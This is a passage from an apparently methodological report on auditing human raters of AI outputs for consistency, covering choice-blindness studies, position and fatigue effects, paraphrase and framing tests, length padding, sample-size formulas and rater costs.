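Dror and colleagues didn't have examiners re-judge old prints without the story, so the study has no baseline flip rate. The retests by Ulery and colleagues give a rough one of about 10% for prints from the same finger, or 31% for identifications that examiners had rated difficult. If each examiner had a 10% chance of changing a verdict without the story, four or more of the five would do so in about one in 2,000 such studies. With a 31% chance, it would happen in about one in 30. Ordinary inconsistency is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the five-year gap between judgments was longer than in the retests. Five examiners are also too few to show how common the effect is.

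If the story were true and other experts had shown that the prints didn't match, an examiner would have good grounds for doubt. The reversals are troubling because the examiners had instructions to set the story aside, and most of them apparently couldn't. The equivalent for AI raters would be to tell them that a response came from a model with a poor safety record and ask them to judge the text alone.

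This sort of test works only if people don't know it is happening. The examiners had signed a form a few months earlier agreeing to be tested at some point in the next 12 months without their knowledge. An auditor could ask salaried raters for the same advance consent. Afterwards, she should tell them exactly what was false and let them withdraw their data. If she tires or rushes raters without deceiving them, the main requirement is that they know about the long session or time limit beforehand and can stop without losing pay.

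### Choice blindness

Wu's experiment misled raters about their own verdicts. It borrows from psychology studies in which researchers secretly swapped the photograph of a face a person had chosen for one they had rejected. People usually then explained why they liked the rejected face.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public dataset of human preferences, with the sides randomised. After some of the choices, a new page showed only one of the two responses, without an A or B label, and asked why the person had preferred it. On six trials this was the response they had chosen, but on four others it was the one they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one".

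91% of the 200 substitutions went undetected. The 18 objections came from 11 people, and the other 39 participants never objected. One participant had chosen an explanation that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

Not every explanation was invented to fit the new text:

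| What the explanation referred to | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The substitution itself | 18 | 9.0% |
| The response the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The substituted response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either | 71 | 35.5% |

So in about a third of the trials, people defended their original choice while looking at the other response. Nine people who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire at the end, so 20 of the 50 showed some awareness of it. Some may have noticed at the time and assumed that the website had a fault. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly said that the response wasn't theirs, so the 91% that passed without such an objection may include some that people noticed.

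Testing whether raters notice a substituted choice doesn't measure whether they would choose the same response again. A rater with a firm preference might skim the explanation page and miss the swap, yet pick the same response every time she saw the pair, while another might catch every swap but reverse half his verdicts a week later. Wu never showed participants the same pair for a second choice, and lists that test as future work. The 91% therefore doesn't measure how often raters change their verdicts, or estimate how many labels in a dataset are wrong. In ordinary rating work, the software records the verdict as soon as the rater gives it, and nobody swaps it afterwards.

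Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, but those labels came from other people, so this figure doesn't measure how stable the participants' own verdicts were.

The experiment could become an invariance audit if an auditor showed raters all ten explained pairs again after a washout interval. This would test for an effect from earlier research that Wu cites, in which people who were misled about which face they had chosen later preferred the face they had been led to believe they chose. The six unswapped pairs would give the baseline flip rate, and a higher rate on the four swapped pairs would mean that misinforming raters about a verdict can change their next verdict on the same pair.

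Wu's participants consented through the platform. When they finished, they read a full written explanation and could withdraw their data, though none did. In the longer version, raters would have to stay misinformed until the second session. The consent form should therefore warn them that some details of the study will be explained only at the end.

### A protocol with early and late slots

For routine audits, randomising positions and repeating some items gives most of the useful information without deceiving anyone about the items. Suppose each rater works through two sessions of 120 items, two weeks apart. The first ten items in each session are for practice and don't count. The next 30 positions are the early slot and the last 30 are the late slot. The software assigns items to positions at random for each rater. It then picks ten items from each slot of the first session to show again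 in the second, five in the same slot and five in the other. All the repeats come about two weeks after the first showing, so the passage of time affects them equally.

Suppose raters mark a certain kind of response as harmful with a probability of 90% in the early slot but only 70% in the late slot, and that they judge afresh each time. The repeats would then show these flip rates:

| | Second showing early | Second showing late |
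|---|---|---|
| First showing early | 18% | 34% |
| First showing late | 34% | 42% |

The right comparison for the 34% is the average of the two same-slot figures, 30%, which leaves an excess of 4 points. Comparing it only with the 18% would wrongly attribute 16 points to the change of slot, because raters in the late slot are less consistent even when the slot stays the same.

The excess flip rate is small because it is the square of the change in probability. If raters choose an option with probability e early and l late, the flip rate is e(1 − l) + l(1 − e) when the slot changes. The average for the two same-slot groups is e(1 − e) + l(1 − l). Subtracting this average from the first rate leaves (e − l)², which here is 0.2², or 0.04. The auditor should therefore look first at the net shift from 90% to 70%. It is much easier to detect, and she can estimate it from every item in the two slots,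 including those she never repeats.

With the repeats, we can compare 42% with 18% and see that raters become more erratic late in a session, which the net shift can't show. If tiredness makes raters stricter on some items and more lenient on others, the repeats will also show excess flips, even if these changes cancel out and the net shift is zero.

To separate tiredness from practice, the auditor can give a random half of the raters a 20-minute break just before the late slot. A break should relieve tiredness but is too short for people to forget what they have learned. If only the rested raters' late verdicts resemble the early ones, tiredness is the likely cause of the change in the other raters' verdicts, and the developer can fix it by scheduling breaks. The auditor should also report how many raters quit before the late slot, since those who stay probably tire least.

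## Rewording the argument

A paraphrase audit tests whether raters give the same verdict on an argument when its wording changes but its claims, evidence and degree of confidence stay the same.

An auditor can reword the output, the question that raters answer about it, or the instructions that explain how to answer. In a small survey, Ghafouri and colleagues kept a chatbot's answer the same and reworded the question, asking people either how much they liked the answer or how much they preferred it. Even that change arguably alters the question's meaning, because "prefer" implies a comparison with another answer.

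*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) paraphrased the scoring criteria in an AI judge's instructions and compared its scores with those it gave under the original wording. The criteria came from several sources, and the most stable set gave a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean that paraphrasing left the order of the responses unchanged. People may be less sensitive to rewording, but an auditor can run the same test on them.

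A developer can limit the harm from the wording of questions and instructions by using the same wording throughout, since it then applies to every response equally. The phrasing of the responses themselves is harder to control. It varies from one response to the next, so it can determine which of two responses a rater prefers.

### Writing and checking the versions

Suppose raters have to say whether this short argument is convincing:

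> The new scheduling software has probably reduced missed appointments at the clinic. The rate fell from 12% to 8% in the three months after staff installed it. A nearby clinic that kept its old software saw no change over the same months.

The auditor starts by listing the claims and the inference that connects them:

1. The rate of missed appointments at the clinic fell from 12% to 8% in the three months after staff installed the software.
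2. A nearby clinic kept its old software.
3. The rate at the nearby clinic did not change over the same months.
4. Claims 1 to 3 make it probable, but not certain, that the new software reduced missed appointments.

She then writes several rewordings and has other people check them against the list:

| Version | Text | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| A | It is likely that fewer patients are missing appointments at the clinic because of its new scheduling software. In the three months after staff installed it, the rate went from 12% down to 8%. At a nearby clinic that still had its old software, the rate stayed the same over those months. | Passes |
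| B | The clinic's new scheduling software is the probable cause of a reduction in missed appointments there. The rate declined from 12% to 8% in the three months following installation, whereas it remained constant over the same period at a nearby clinic that retained its existing software. | Passes |
| C | The new scheduling software has cut missed appointments at the clinic. The rate fell from 12% to 8% in the three months after staff installed it. A nearby clinic that kept its old software saw no change over the same months. | Fails, because it drops "probably" and so makes the conclusion more certain |
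| D | The new scheduling software has probably reduced missed appointments at the clinic. The rate fell from 12% to 8% in the three months after staff installed it. A nearby clinic that kept its old software saw no improvement over the same months. | Fails, because "no improvement" would also be true if the rate at the nearby clinic had risen |

The checkers should be people who neither wrote the versions nor will rate them. Each checker reads a reworded text on its own and writes down its claims and the confidence expressed in each. She then compares her notes with the auditor's list and marks anything added, lost or made more or less certain. A checker who starts from the list will tend to tick off the claims she expects and overlook new ones.

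The auditor should also plant some faulty versions, such as C and D, to see whether the checkers catch them. If they don't, their approval of the other versions means little. Adding checkers helps less than it would if their misses were independent, because a change subtle enough to get past one checker will often get past the others too. If three checkers each missed a fifth of the changes independently, fewer than one change in 100 would get past all three.

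The original and the two versions that passed go to raters. The software should choose a version at random for each rater and each argument, so that nobody sees only the formal ones. After a washout interval, half of the raters see the same version again and the other half see a different one. The flip rate among raters who see the same version is the baseline.

Suppose 300 raters judge the argument, 100 for each version, and 62% find the original convincing, compared with 60% for version A and 47% for version B. In the second session, 18% of those who see the same version flip, compared with 26% of those who see a different one. The formal wording of version B has then lowered support for the argument by about 15 points, and changing the version has added 8 points to the flip rate. Both differences are rough estimates, and the 8 points could easily be due to chance, so a real audit would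 use many arguments.

### Why each argument needs several rewordings

If the auditor had written only version A, she would have found a net shift of 2 points and might have concluded that wording hardly matters, whereas with only version B she would have found a shift of 15 points and concluded the opposite. Each result would be a fair estimate for that pair of wordings, but she could not use either to predict the effect of another rewording.

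Recruiting more raters would not solve this problem. With 10,000 raters, she could measure the difference between the original and version A precisely and still know nothing about version B. The wordings are a sample of all the ways to make the argument, and they add their own variation to the results ("Sample size and cost"). With four accepted versions of each argument, she can compare six pairs of wordings instead of one.

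The versions should also differ in several ways, such as vocabulary, sentence length and formality. To test a single feature, an auditor can change it in the same direction across many arguments. From the clinic example alone, she can't tell whether version B lost support because it was formal or because of something else in its wording. If the formal versions of 40 arguments all lost support, formality would be the likely cause.

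### The PluriHarms ratings

Most existing datasets contain no deliberate rewordings, but some contain requests that happen to be similar. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar requests in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs and judged three of them equivalent. Those three pairs provided 281 cases in which one person rated both requests. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

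The results varied a great deal between the pairs:

| Subject of the two requests | Raters | Mean rating, first wording | Mean rating, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of bank executives | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Defeating a reactor's safety controls | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The pair about executives isn't really a pair of paraphrases. One request is about the degrees that senior executives usually hold, and the other is about where the current chief executive studied. The two questions are different but equally harmless, so most people rated both close to zero. Excluding this pair raises the overall share of ratings more than 30 points apart from 16.7% to 23%.

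The pair about the app shows why it helps to have the same person rate both versions. The mean ratings differ by only 1.1 points, so a between-rater study would probably have found no effect. Yet more than a fifth of the raters changed their rating by over 30 points, some up and some down. Some may have reacted to the wording in opposite ways, or they may have been inconsistent. Nobody rated the same wording twice, so there is no baseline for telling these explanations apart.

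Wavering is a poor explanation for the reactor pair, because it would not lower the average rating by 15 points. One rater gave the two requests scores of 100 and 0, the extreme case described in "What an invariance audit of raters is". But the 15-point drop is also a reason to doubt that the requests are equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four other pairs differed in a way that *should* affect the ratings, yet three of those pairs moved the average by only 5 to 6 points. Either the raters cared more about phrasing than about real differences in harm, or the two reactor requests differ more than the researchers thought, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

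The doubt comes partly from how Ghafouri and colleagues found the pairs. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. They kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.70, where 1 is the maximum, and no pair in PluriHarms scored above 0.80. The researchers themselves judged that four of the seven pairs that met the threshold were not equivalent. In one pair, for example, the requests concerned children of different ages. In another, only one request stated a protective purpose.

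A high similarity score shows that two texts are about similar things, but a paraphrase must also make the same claims. Versions C and D of the clinic argument would probably score as very similar to the original because they differ from it by only a few words. Embeddings can help an auditor find candidate paraphrases in a large dataset, but people still have to check them. Ghafouri and colleagues had one researcher decide which pairs were equivalent, and they acknowledge that independent checks would make the result more convincing.

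Three pairs are also too few to show how often another rewording would change people's ratings, even with 281 observations. Rates of 5%, 22% and 24% suggest that the frequency depends heavily on the request.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested two pairs of harm requests in their survey. The average rating moved by 17.7 points between wordings, and the shift was statistically significant for only one pair. This result agrees with the larger dataset, but the survey had only 15 participants.

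### Framing effects on moral judgments

Psychologists have studied wording for much longer, usually by describing the same outcome as a gain or as a loss. In a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Participants chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Of those told that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% of those told that 400 people would die under it.

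McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments of this type with 49,564 participants. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. In experiments where each person saw only one version, d was 0.50. On a yes-or-no question that would otherwise split evenly, this corresponds to a net shift of roughly 20 percentage points.

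The true effect is probably smaller. Small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and suspiciously many published results only just reached statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 simulated results to stand in for the missing ones, d fell to 0.22, which corresponds to a shift of roughly 9 or 10 points. This is only an estimate, because the correction assumes that the missing results would mirror the published ones.

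They also report a d of 0.67 for experiments in which the same people saw both versions. This d divides by how much individual changes vary, not by how much people differ from each other, so it does not mean that the effect was larger in those experiments.

The effect was almost exactly the same online as in person, and students did not differ significantly from other people. Raters recruited over the internet are therefore unlikely to be immune. However, about 85% of the results came from the disease problem or a variation on it, so they are much better evidence about the contrast between saving and dying than about rewording in general. Researchers chose that contrast because they expected it to influence people, and an ordinary paraphrase will often have less effect.

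Critics also dispute whether the versions are equivalent. McDonald and colleagues required both versions to have the same expected outcome, which is less strict than requiring them to make the same claims. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be, because the sentence doesn't say what happens to the rest. A checker comparing this with "400 people will die" might reject the pair for the same reason as version D of the clinic argument.

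Demaree-Cotton argued that even significant effects leave about 80% of moral verdicts unchanged. But her evidence is mostly about order. Only 4 of the 30 significant effects in her survey came from changes in wording, and by her method those left an average of 72% of verdicts unchanged. All four came from replacing "you" with a man called Jim or John. She doubts that this change is morally irrelevant, because people know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's.

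Two of those results also show how an average can hide the effect of wording. Participants judged whether someone was morally obliged to shoot one person to save several others. Among non-philosophers, 19% said yes when the person with the gun was "you" and 53% when it was Jim. Among philosophers, the figures shifted in the opposite direction, from 36% to 9%. In a pool with equal numbers of both groups, support would have moved only from 27.5% to 31%.

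McDonald and colleagues reject the 80% figure because it comes from differences between groups. Demaree-Cotton herself raises the related question of whether wording decides a fifth of everybody's verdicts or all the verdicts of a fifth of the people. Comparisons between groups can't distinguish these possibilities, but an audit can if each rater judges many reworded arguments. The difference matters because a developer could train a small group of susceptible raters but would need to redesign the task if everyone was affected.

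For the same reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argued that researchers should give the same people both versions. They tested four types of framing effect this way and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. Such studies also need a baseline, as the reversals in their later retest of moral dilemmas show (see "Showing the same item to the same rater again").

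Whether 80% stability is enough also depends on the purpose. Demaree-Cotton asked whether people are justified in trusting their moral intuitions without further argument, and 80% may well be enough for that. It may not be enough for training a reward model, which can learn to prefer a certain phrasing if the other 20% of verdicts consistently favour it.

### Adding length without adding content

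The best evidence that raters respond to a superficial feature comes from a trial with scientists. For *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues selected ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and made each one longer without making it more useful. They repeated headings as sentences, copied the summary into other parts of the review, pasted in the paper's abstract and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

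Each of 458 people who had reviewed or supervised reviews for the conference then judged one review, with the paper available to consult. The software randomly gave each person the original or the padded version, and the researchers did not tell them the study was about length. The padded reviews scored an average of 4.29 on a seven-point quality scale, against 3.73 for the originals. If a random reader of a review's padded version were compared with a random reader of its original, the padded version would get the higher score 64% of the time, counting ties as half.

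The judges also rated specific qualities on five-point scales. Padding raised the score for covering everything a review should by 0.83 points and the score for understanding the paper by 0.25, so asking about separate criteria did not prevent length from affecting the ratings. Seniority did not clearly help either, as the 124 judges who had supervised other reviewers still rated the padded versions 0.39 points higher.

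Goldberg and colleagues took care not to improve the reviews when padding them, but they don't report having independent people check this. A pasted abstract might be convenient for someone who hasn't read the paper, but padding also makes a review slower to read, which is a good reason to mark it down. It would be hard to argue that the padded reviews deserved half a point more. Because ten different reviews received the same kinds of padding, the result is also better evidence about padding in general than a single pair would be.

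Each person saw only one version, so the trial measures only the net shift. It also took place outside the real review process, and people might take more care when their scores have consequences.

AI judges have a similar weakness. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) found that a GPT-4o judge gave responses higher scores after they added the same fixed sentences to all of them. Its scores also rose when GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 rephrased the responses. If an auditor uses a model to write all the alternatives to a human-written original, raters may be responding to the model's general style. Having the model rewrite the original as well would make the comparison fairer.

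### Confident and cautious answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied whether a confident tone makes errors harder to spot. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark the errors in the answers. The workers missed more factual errors in the confident answers than in ordinary ones, and fewer in the cautious answers.

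The models wrote new answers under each instruction, so the facts in them could change, and this was therefore not a paraphrase audit. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the main analysis left refusals out. To estimate how many errors the answers really contained, the three researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The result depends on the gap between their count and the crowdworkers', so errors in their checking would affect it. They acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

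Crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for errors.

This would be hard to turn into a strict test of wording, because confidence is often part of what a text claims. "The bridge is safe" and "the bridge is probably safe" are different claims, and a checker should reject one as a paraphrase of the other. An auditor can avoid the problem by keeping every "probably" and "might" and changing only the tone around them, for instance by making sentences more direct, but she will then be testing a weaker change than the one Hosking and colleagues made.

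The difference in meaning does not excuse the raters here, though. A false statement is arguably a smaller error when made tentatively than when made confidently, so careful raters should have been stricter with the confident answers, but these raters let more errors through in them.

Hosking and colleagues found another sign that general impressions affect specific judgments. As an attention check, they sometimes showed workers an obviously irrelevant response, which a model had written for a different request. Workers had instructions to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, so the irrelevance should not have affected that judgment. They still marked more factual errors in these responses. They may have decided that a response was bad and then assumed it was inaccurate as well.

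The more assertive answers also received higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that tone raised the scores, because better answers may also sound more assertive. Training on human preferences may make models more assertive. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the models they compared differed in many other ways.

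### Confirming that an edit is harmless

An experiment on style needs evidence that the edits did not make the texts better or worse. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected such evidence from people before drawing conclusions about AI judges. Their edits followed formats from earlier research, including work by Chen and colleagues (2024), which they also cite as evidence that AI judges disagree with human raters. Two of the edits rewrote the answer itself, one changing its length slightly and the other its tone.

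For each of these two edits, the researchers sampled 250 pairs of an original answer and its edited version. Three computer science graduate students compared each pair on factual consistency, logical coherence, completeness and overall quality. They used a five-point scale on which 3 meant the versions were equivalent and lower scores meant the edited version was worse. All the average scores were between 2.94 and 3.02.

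An ordinary significance test found no difference between these averages and 3. That is weak evidence on its own, because a study with few raters will often miss a real difference. Xu and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that there is a difference large enough to matter. They set that threshold at 0.30 points and tested whether they could rule out an average of 2.70 or below and an average of 3.30 or above. They could rule out both in every case. For the lowest average, 2.94, the 90% interval runs from about 2.88 to 3.00, well inside these limits.

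An auditor can borrow this method, but an average close to 3 doesn't show that every edit was harmless. For the change in length, raters judged that the edit had made the answer worse in 6.3% of the individual ratings of overall quality, or about 47 of 750. Those ratings were spread over between 16 and 47 of the 250 pairs. The auditor should look at those pairs and remove any in which the edit changed the content.

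People can also consider two texts equally good when their claims differ. In the paper's example of a negative tone, the original answer explains that a man lying on moss and looking up at trees is probably in a forest. The edited version adds that the moss is damp and the forest miserable. These additions hardly matter for a multiple-choice question about where the man is, but similar ones in a medical or legal answer could justify a different verdict.

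Using this check to audit people raises a more basic problem. Xu and colleagues could use human ratings of quality as their standard because they were testing AI judges, but an audit of human raters tests those ratings. If the checkers share the raters' taste for long answers, they will report that padding improved a text, and the auditor will throw out the edits that would have revealed the bias. Her checkers should compare the claims, as in the clinic example, and leave judgments of quality to the raters.

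Showing raters both versions together can also hide a bias. Xu and colleagues also tested edits that added a note to an otherwise unchanged answer, such as a claim that most previous reviewers had disliked it. The students again rated the versions as equivalent, while one AI judge lowered its score by an average of 1.56 points on a ten-point scale when the note was unfavourable. This suggests that people can disregard such notes when they see both versions together and it is obvious that nothing else has changed, but it doesn't show that they would do so if they saw only the version with the note. Goldberg and colleagues found their length effect in people who saw only one version, as raters usually do when they score outputs one at a time.

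## Sample size and cost

An auditor can often detect a net shift with a few hundred verdicts but may need tens of thousands to detect the same effect in the flip rate. The difference comes from the squared term from the protocol with early and late slots, and that term applies to any change an auditor might test.

### Excess flips and net shifts

If a rater picks response A with probability p under one version of an item and q under the other, and makes each judgment independently, her flip rate between versions exceeds the average of her two baseline flip rates by (p − q)². This follows from the same algebra as for the two slots. A shift of 10 percentage points therefore adds one flip per hundred pairs of verdicts, a shift of 20 adds four, and a shift of 30 adds nine.

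Raters won't all respond to a change in the same way. For a whole pool, the average squared shift equals the square of the average shift plus the variance between raters:

excess flips = (net shift)² + variance of individual shifts

| What the change does to the share choosing A | Net shift | Excess flips per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves every rater from 55% to 45% | 10 points | 1 |
| Moves half the raters from 60% to 40% and leaves the rest at 50% | 10 points | 2 |
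| Moves half the raters from 65% to 35% and the rest from 35% to 65% | 0 points | 9 |

When every rater moves from 55% to 45%, an auditor needs about 390 raters per version for an 80% chance of detecting the net shift. For the same chance of detecting the one extra flip per hundred, she needs about 39,000 pairs of verdicts that compare the versions and another 39,000 that repeat a version. When raters move 30 points in opposite directions, there is no net shift to detect, but about 480 pairs of each kind are enough to detect the excess flips.

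The formula also helps interpret small audits. In the opening example, a swap lowered A's share by 10 points and produced 30 flips per hundred, six more than the baseline of 24. If the swap had affected everyone equally, it would have added only one. Either the other five came from chance, which is quite possible with groups of 100, or the raters' individual shifts varied with a standard deviation of about 22 points.

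The formula assumes that raters judge each presentation afresh. If they remember unchanged items better than changed ones, the auditor will find excess flips even if the change has no effect.

### McNemar's test

When the same raters judge both versions, McNemar's test checks whether more of them flipped one way than the other. Suppose 40 raters say whether they find an argument convincing in its original wording and in a new one:

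| | New wording: convincing | New wording: not convincing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: convincing | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| Original: not convincing | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Support fell from 70% to 50%. The test ignores the 28 raters who gave the same verdict twice, because they give no evidence about the direction of any effect. If wording made no difference, each of the other 12 would be equally likely to have flipped either way, like 12 coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, occurs in 158 of the 4,096 possible sequences, or 3.9%. By the usual 5% standard, the auditor would conclude that the wording had an effect.

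With larger numbers of flips, she can square the difference between the counts of the two kinds, divide by their total, and compare the result with 3.84. The position swap described earlier produced 28 flips of one kind and 9 of the other, which gives 19² / 37 = 9.8, well above 3.84. As with a position swap, half the raters should see each version first.

Using the same raters for both versions reduces the number of verdicts needed only if the raters hold fairly steady views. To detect a fall from 70% to 50% with 80% power when 30% of raters flip, as in the table, an audit needs about 57 raters and 114 verdicts. If all raters were equally likely to find the argument convincing and their verdicts varied only by chance, half the raters would flip. The audit would then need about 96 raters and 192 verdicts, which is no better than asking different people about each version.

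### Verdicts needed for common effects

A test with 80% power detects a real effect of the planned size four times in five. With a two-sided error rate of 5%, it also gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no effect. If the software randomises sides, half the verdicts should go to the first position however good the responses are. The number of verdicts needed to detect a different share, P, is:

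n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(P(1 − P)))² / (P − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the error rate and the 0.84 from the power. For a share of 60%, the part in brackets is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Its square is 1.94, and dividing by 0.1² gives 194.

| Share choosing the first position | Independent verdicts needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52.5% | about 3,140 |

Each time the effect halves, the audit needs about four times as many verdicts. Raising the power to 90% takes about a third more.

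Comparing two groups takes more verdicts because both have sampling error. To detect a drop in approval of a single output from 70% under one version to 50% under another, the auditor needs about 93 raters per version, or 186 in total. Testing many outputs this way also produces false flags (see "Flagging single outputs or describing the rater pool").

An auditor who hopes to show that position doesn't matter needs a larger sample. With 194 verdicts, an even split would be compatible with a true share from 43% to 57%. If position really has no effect, she needs about 860 verdicts for an 80% chance of showing that the share lies within 5 points of 50%, and about 3,430 for the same chance of showing that it lies within 2.5 points.

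### Several verdicts from each rater

These figures assume independent verdicts, but verdicts from one rater tend to resemble each other. If each rater gives m verdicts, the auditor has to multiply the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here r is the correlation between two verdicts by the same rater, measured on whatever the audit tests. In a position audit, an r of 0.05 means that individual raters' rates of choosing the first position have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

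If each rater gives 50 verdicts and r is 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, so detecting a 52.5% share takes about 10,800 verdicts from 217 raters. Extra verdicts from the same raters soon add little, and the audit needs at least 157 raters (3,140 × 0.05) however many verdicts each gives, because one rater's verdicts always carry less information than 20 independent ones.

Most datasets reuse raters, and ignoring this can make results look far more certain than they are. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used existing human labels to simulate comparisons between two AI models, partly scrambling one model's responses to make it worse. In one dataset, the same raters labelled all 20 comments in a batch. For this dataset, 500 labels were enough to tell the models apart by accuracy when the simulation drew separate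 raters for each comment, but 2,500 were needed when it kept each batch's raters together.

The fivefold increase is approximate because Pandita and colleagues tried only a few budgets, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 labels. The true ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 10. On some other measures, the required budget only doubled. In a second dataset, all 123 raters had labelled all 350 conversations. With 5,000 labels, ignoring the overlap between raters in the simulation made the evidence look stronger than it was, giving a p-value of 0.019 instead of 0.045.

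### Raters, items and wordings as random factors

A statistician treats a factor as fixed if the conclusions concern only the cases in the study, and as random if those cases are a sample from a larger set. A developer who will employ the same 20 raters next year could reasonably treat them as fixed. Usually, though, the auditor wants her results to apply to new raters, new items and new wordings, so all three should be random. The uncertainty in the average shift then comes from four sources:

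variance of the average shift = (variance between raters / number of raters) + (variance between items / number of items) + (variance between wordings / number of wordings) + (remaining noise / number of verdicts)

The auditor can reduce each term only by increasing its denominator. If the effect of rewording has a standard deviation of 10 points across wordings, a study of one rewording has a standard error of at least 10 points, however many raters take part. With one rewording of each of 40 arguments, the error from wording falls to 1.6 points. To learn about rewording in general, the auditor should add arguments before adding versions of each one. A few arguments still need several versions so that she can separate the variance between wordings from the variance between arguments.

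Pandita and colleagues review earlier work which found that adding raters per item usually made comparisons of AI models more reliable than adding items did. This won't hold for every audit, because the better choice depends on which source of variance is largest. If a position effect is similar for all raters but differs a lot between close and lopsided pairs, adding pairs will help more than adding raters.

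Another way to choose the number of raters is to recalculate the results with smaller and smaller subsets of existing data. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which had people compare synthetic voices in Indian languages, found that 100 to 200 raters gave nearly the same ranking of the systems as the full set, although the scores were still quite uncertain. The method is useful for planning a ranking, but it's a poor test for bias. If most raters favour the first voice they hear, a subset will agree with the full data because both contain the same bias.

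### Reader studies in radiology

Radiologists have a well-developed way of planning such studies, the multireader multicase design. Several radiologists read the same scans under each condition, and the analysis treats both readers and cases as random. *Four-dimensional Computed Tomography Imaging in Primary Hyperparathyroidism* (Krol, Duteweert and colleagues, 2025) used this design to test whether radiologists could locate small neck tumours with fewer images per patient, and so less radiation.

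The team first ran a pilot to estimate how much results varied between readers, between cases and between readings, then used software to calculate the power of different combinations of readers and cases. Nine readers with 30 cases would give 80% power to show that fewer images did not reduce accuracy by more than 0.05, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team recruited 13 readers, who each read the same 30 cases in five rounds, in random order and at least four weeks apart.

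Nine readers and 30 cases are far fewer than the numbers above, partly because each reader judged every case in every round. An easy case is easy in every round, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison. An audit gets the same benefit when each rater judges both versions of each item. The sample size needed then depends on how much the effect of the change varies between raters and items, which the auditor's pilot should estimate.

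The results also show why subgroups need their own power calculation. Every reduced set of images passed the test for all 13 readers together, but only one of the four passed for the six general radiologists. Krol and colleagues concluded that less experienced readers need more images. However, this group's average accuracy was slightly higher with every reduced set than with the full one. With a single set of images, for example, the difference was 0.009 in favour of fewer images, with an interval from −0.059 to 0.077. Six readers were too few to rule out a loss of 0.05. An auditor who wants to compare experts with crowdworkers likewise needs to recruit enough of each.

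The radiology study could check its readers against surgical reports, which an audit without an answer key cannot do. This difference affects what the results mean, but not how to plan the sample.

A pilot is less useful for choosing the size of effect to look for. With 20 raters, the estimated shift could easily be double the true one, and a study planned around that estimate would be much too small. The auditor should instead decide how large a shift must be to matter, given how the developer uses the data.

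### Pay per verdict

Keswani and colleagues paid their participants $12 an hour. If a rater takes three minutes to read and compare two chatbot answers, each verdict costs $0.60 at that rate. The next table assumes three minutes per verdict for every audit and excludes platform fees and time spent on instructions. Its two higher rates are median advertised rates for AI training work in December 2026.

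| Goal | Verdicts | Hours | At $12 an hour | At $50 an hour | At $90 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect one output's fall from 70% to 50% | 186 | 9.3 | $112 | $465 | $837 |
| Detect a 60% first-position share | 194 | 9.7 | $116 | $485 | $873 |
| Detect a 52.5% share, independent verdicts | 3,140 | 157 | $1,884 | $7,850 | $14,130 |
| Detect a 52.5% share, 50 verdicts per rater, r = 0.05 | 10,800 | 540 | $6,480 | $27,000 | $48,600 |
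| Detect one extra flip per hundred | 157,000 | 7,850 | $94,200 | $392,500 | $706,500 |

The $50 rate is the median of 3,262 rates advertised on 49 platforms, according to the job board AITraining.jobs in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), which gave a typical range of $35 to $150. For roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* put the median at $90 for mathematics and science, and the same for safety testing. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*, reported a similar average of $86 an hour, as given by the recruitment company Mercor for its own rates.

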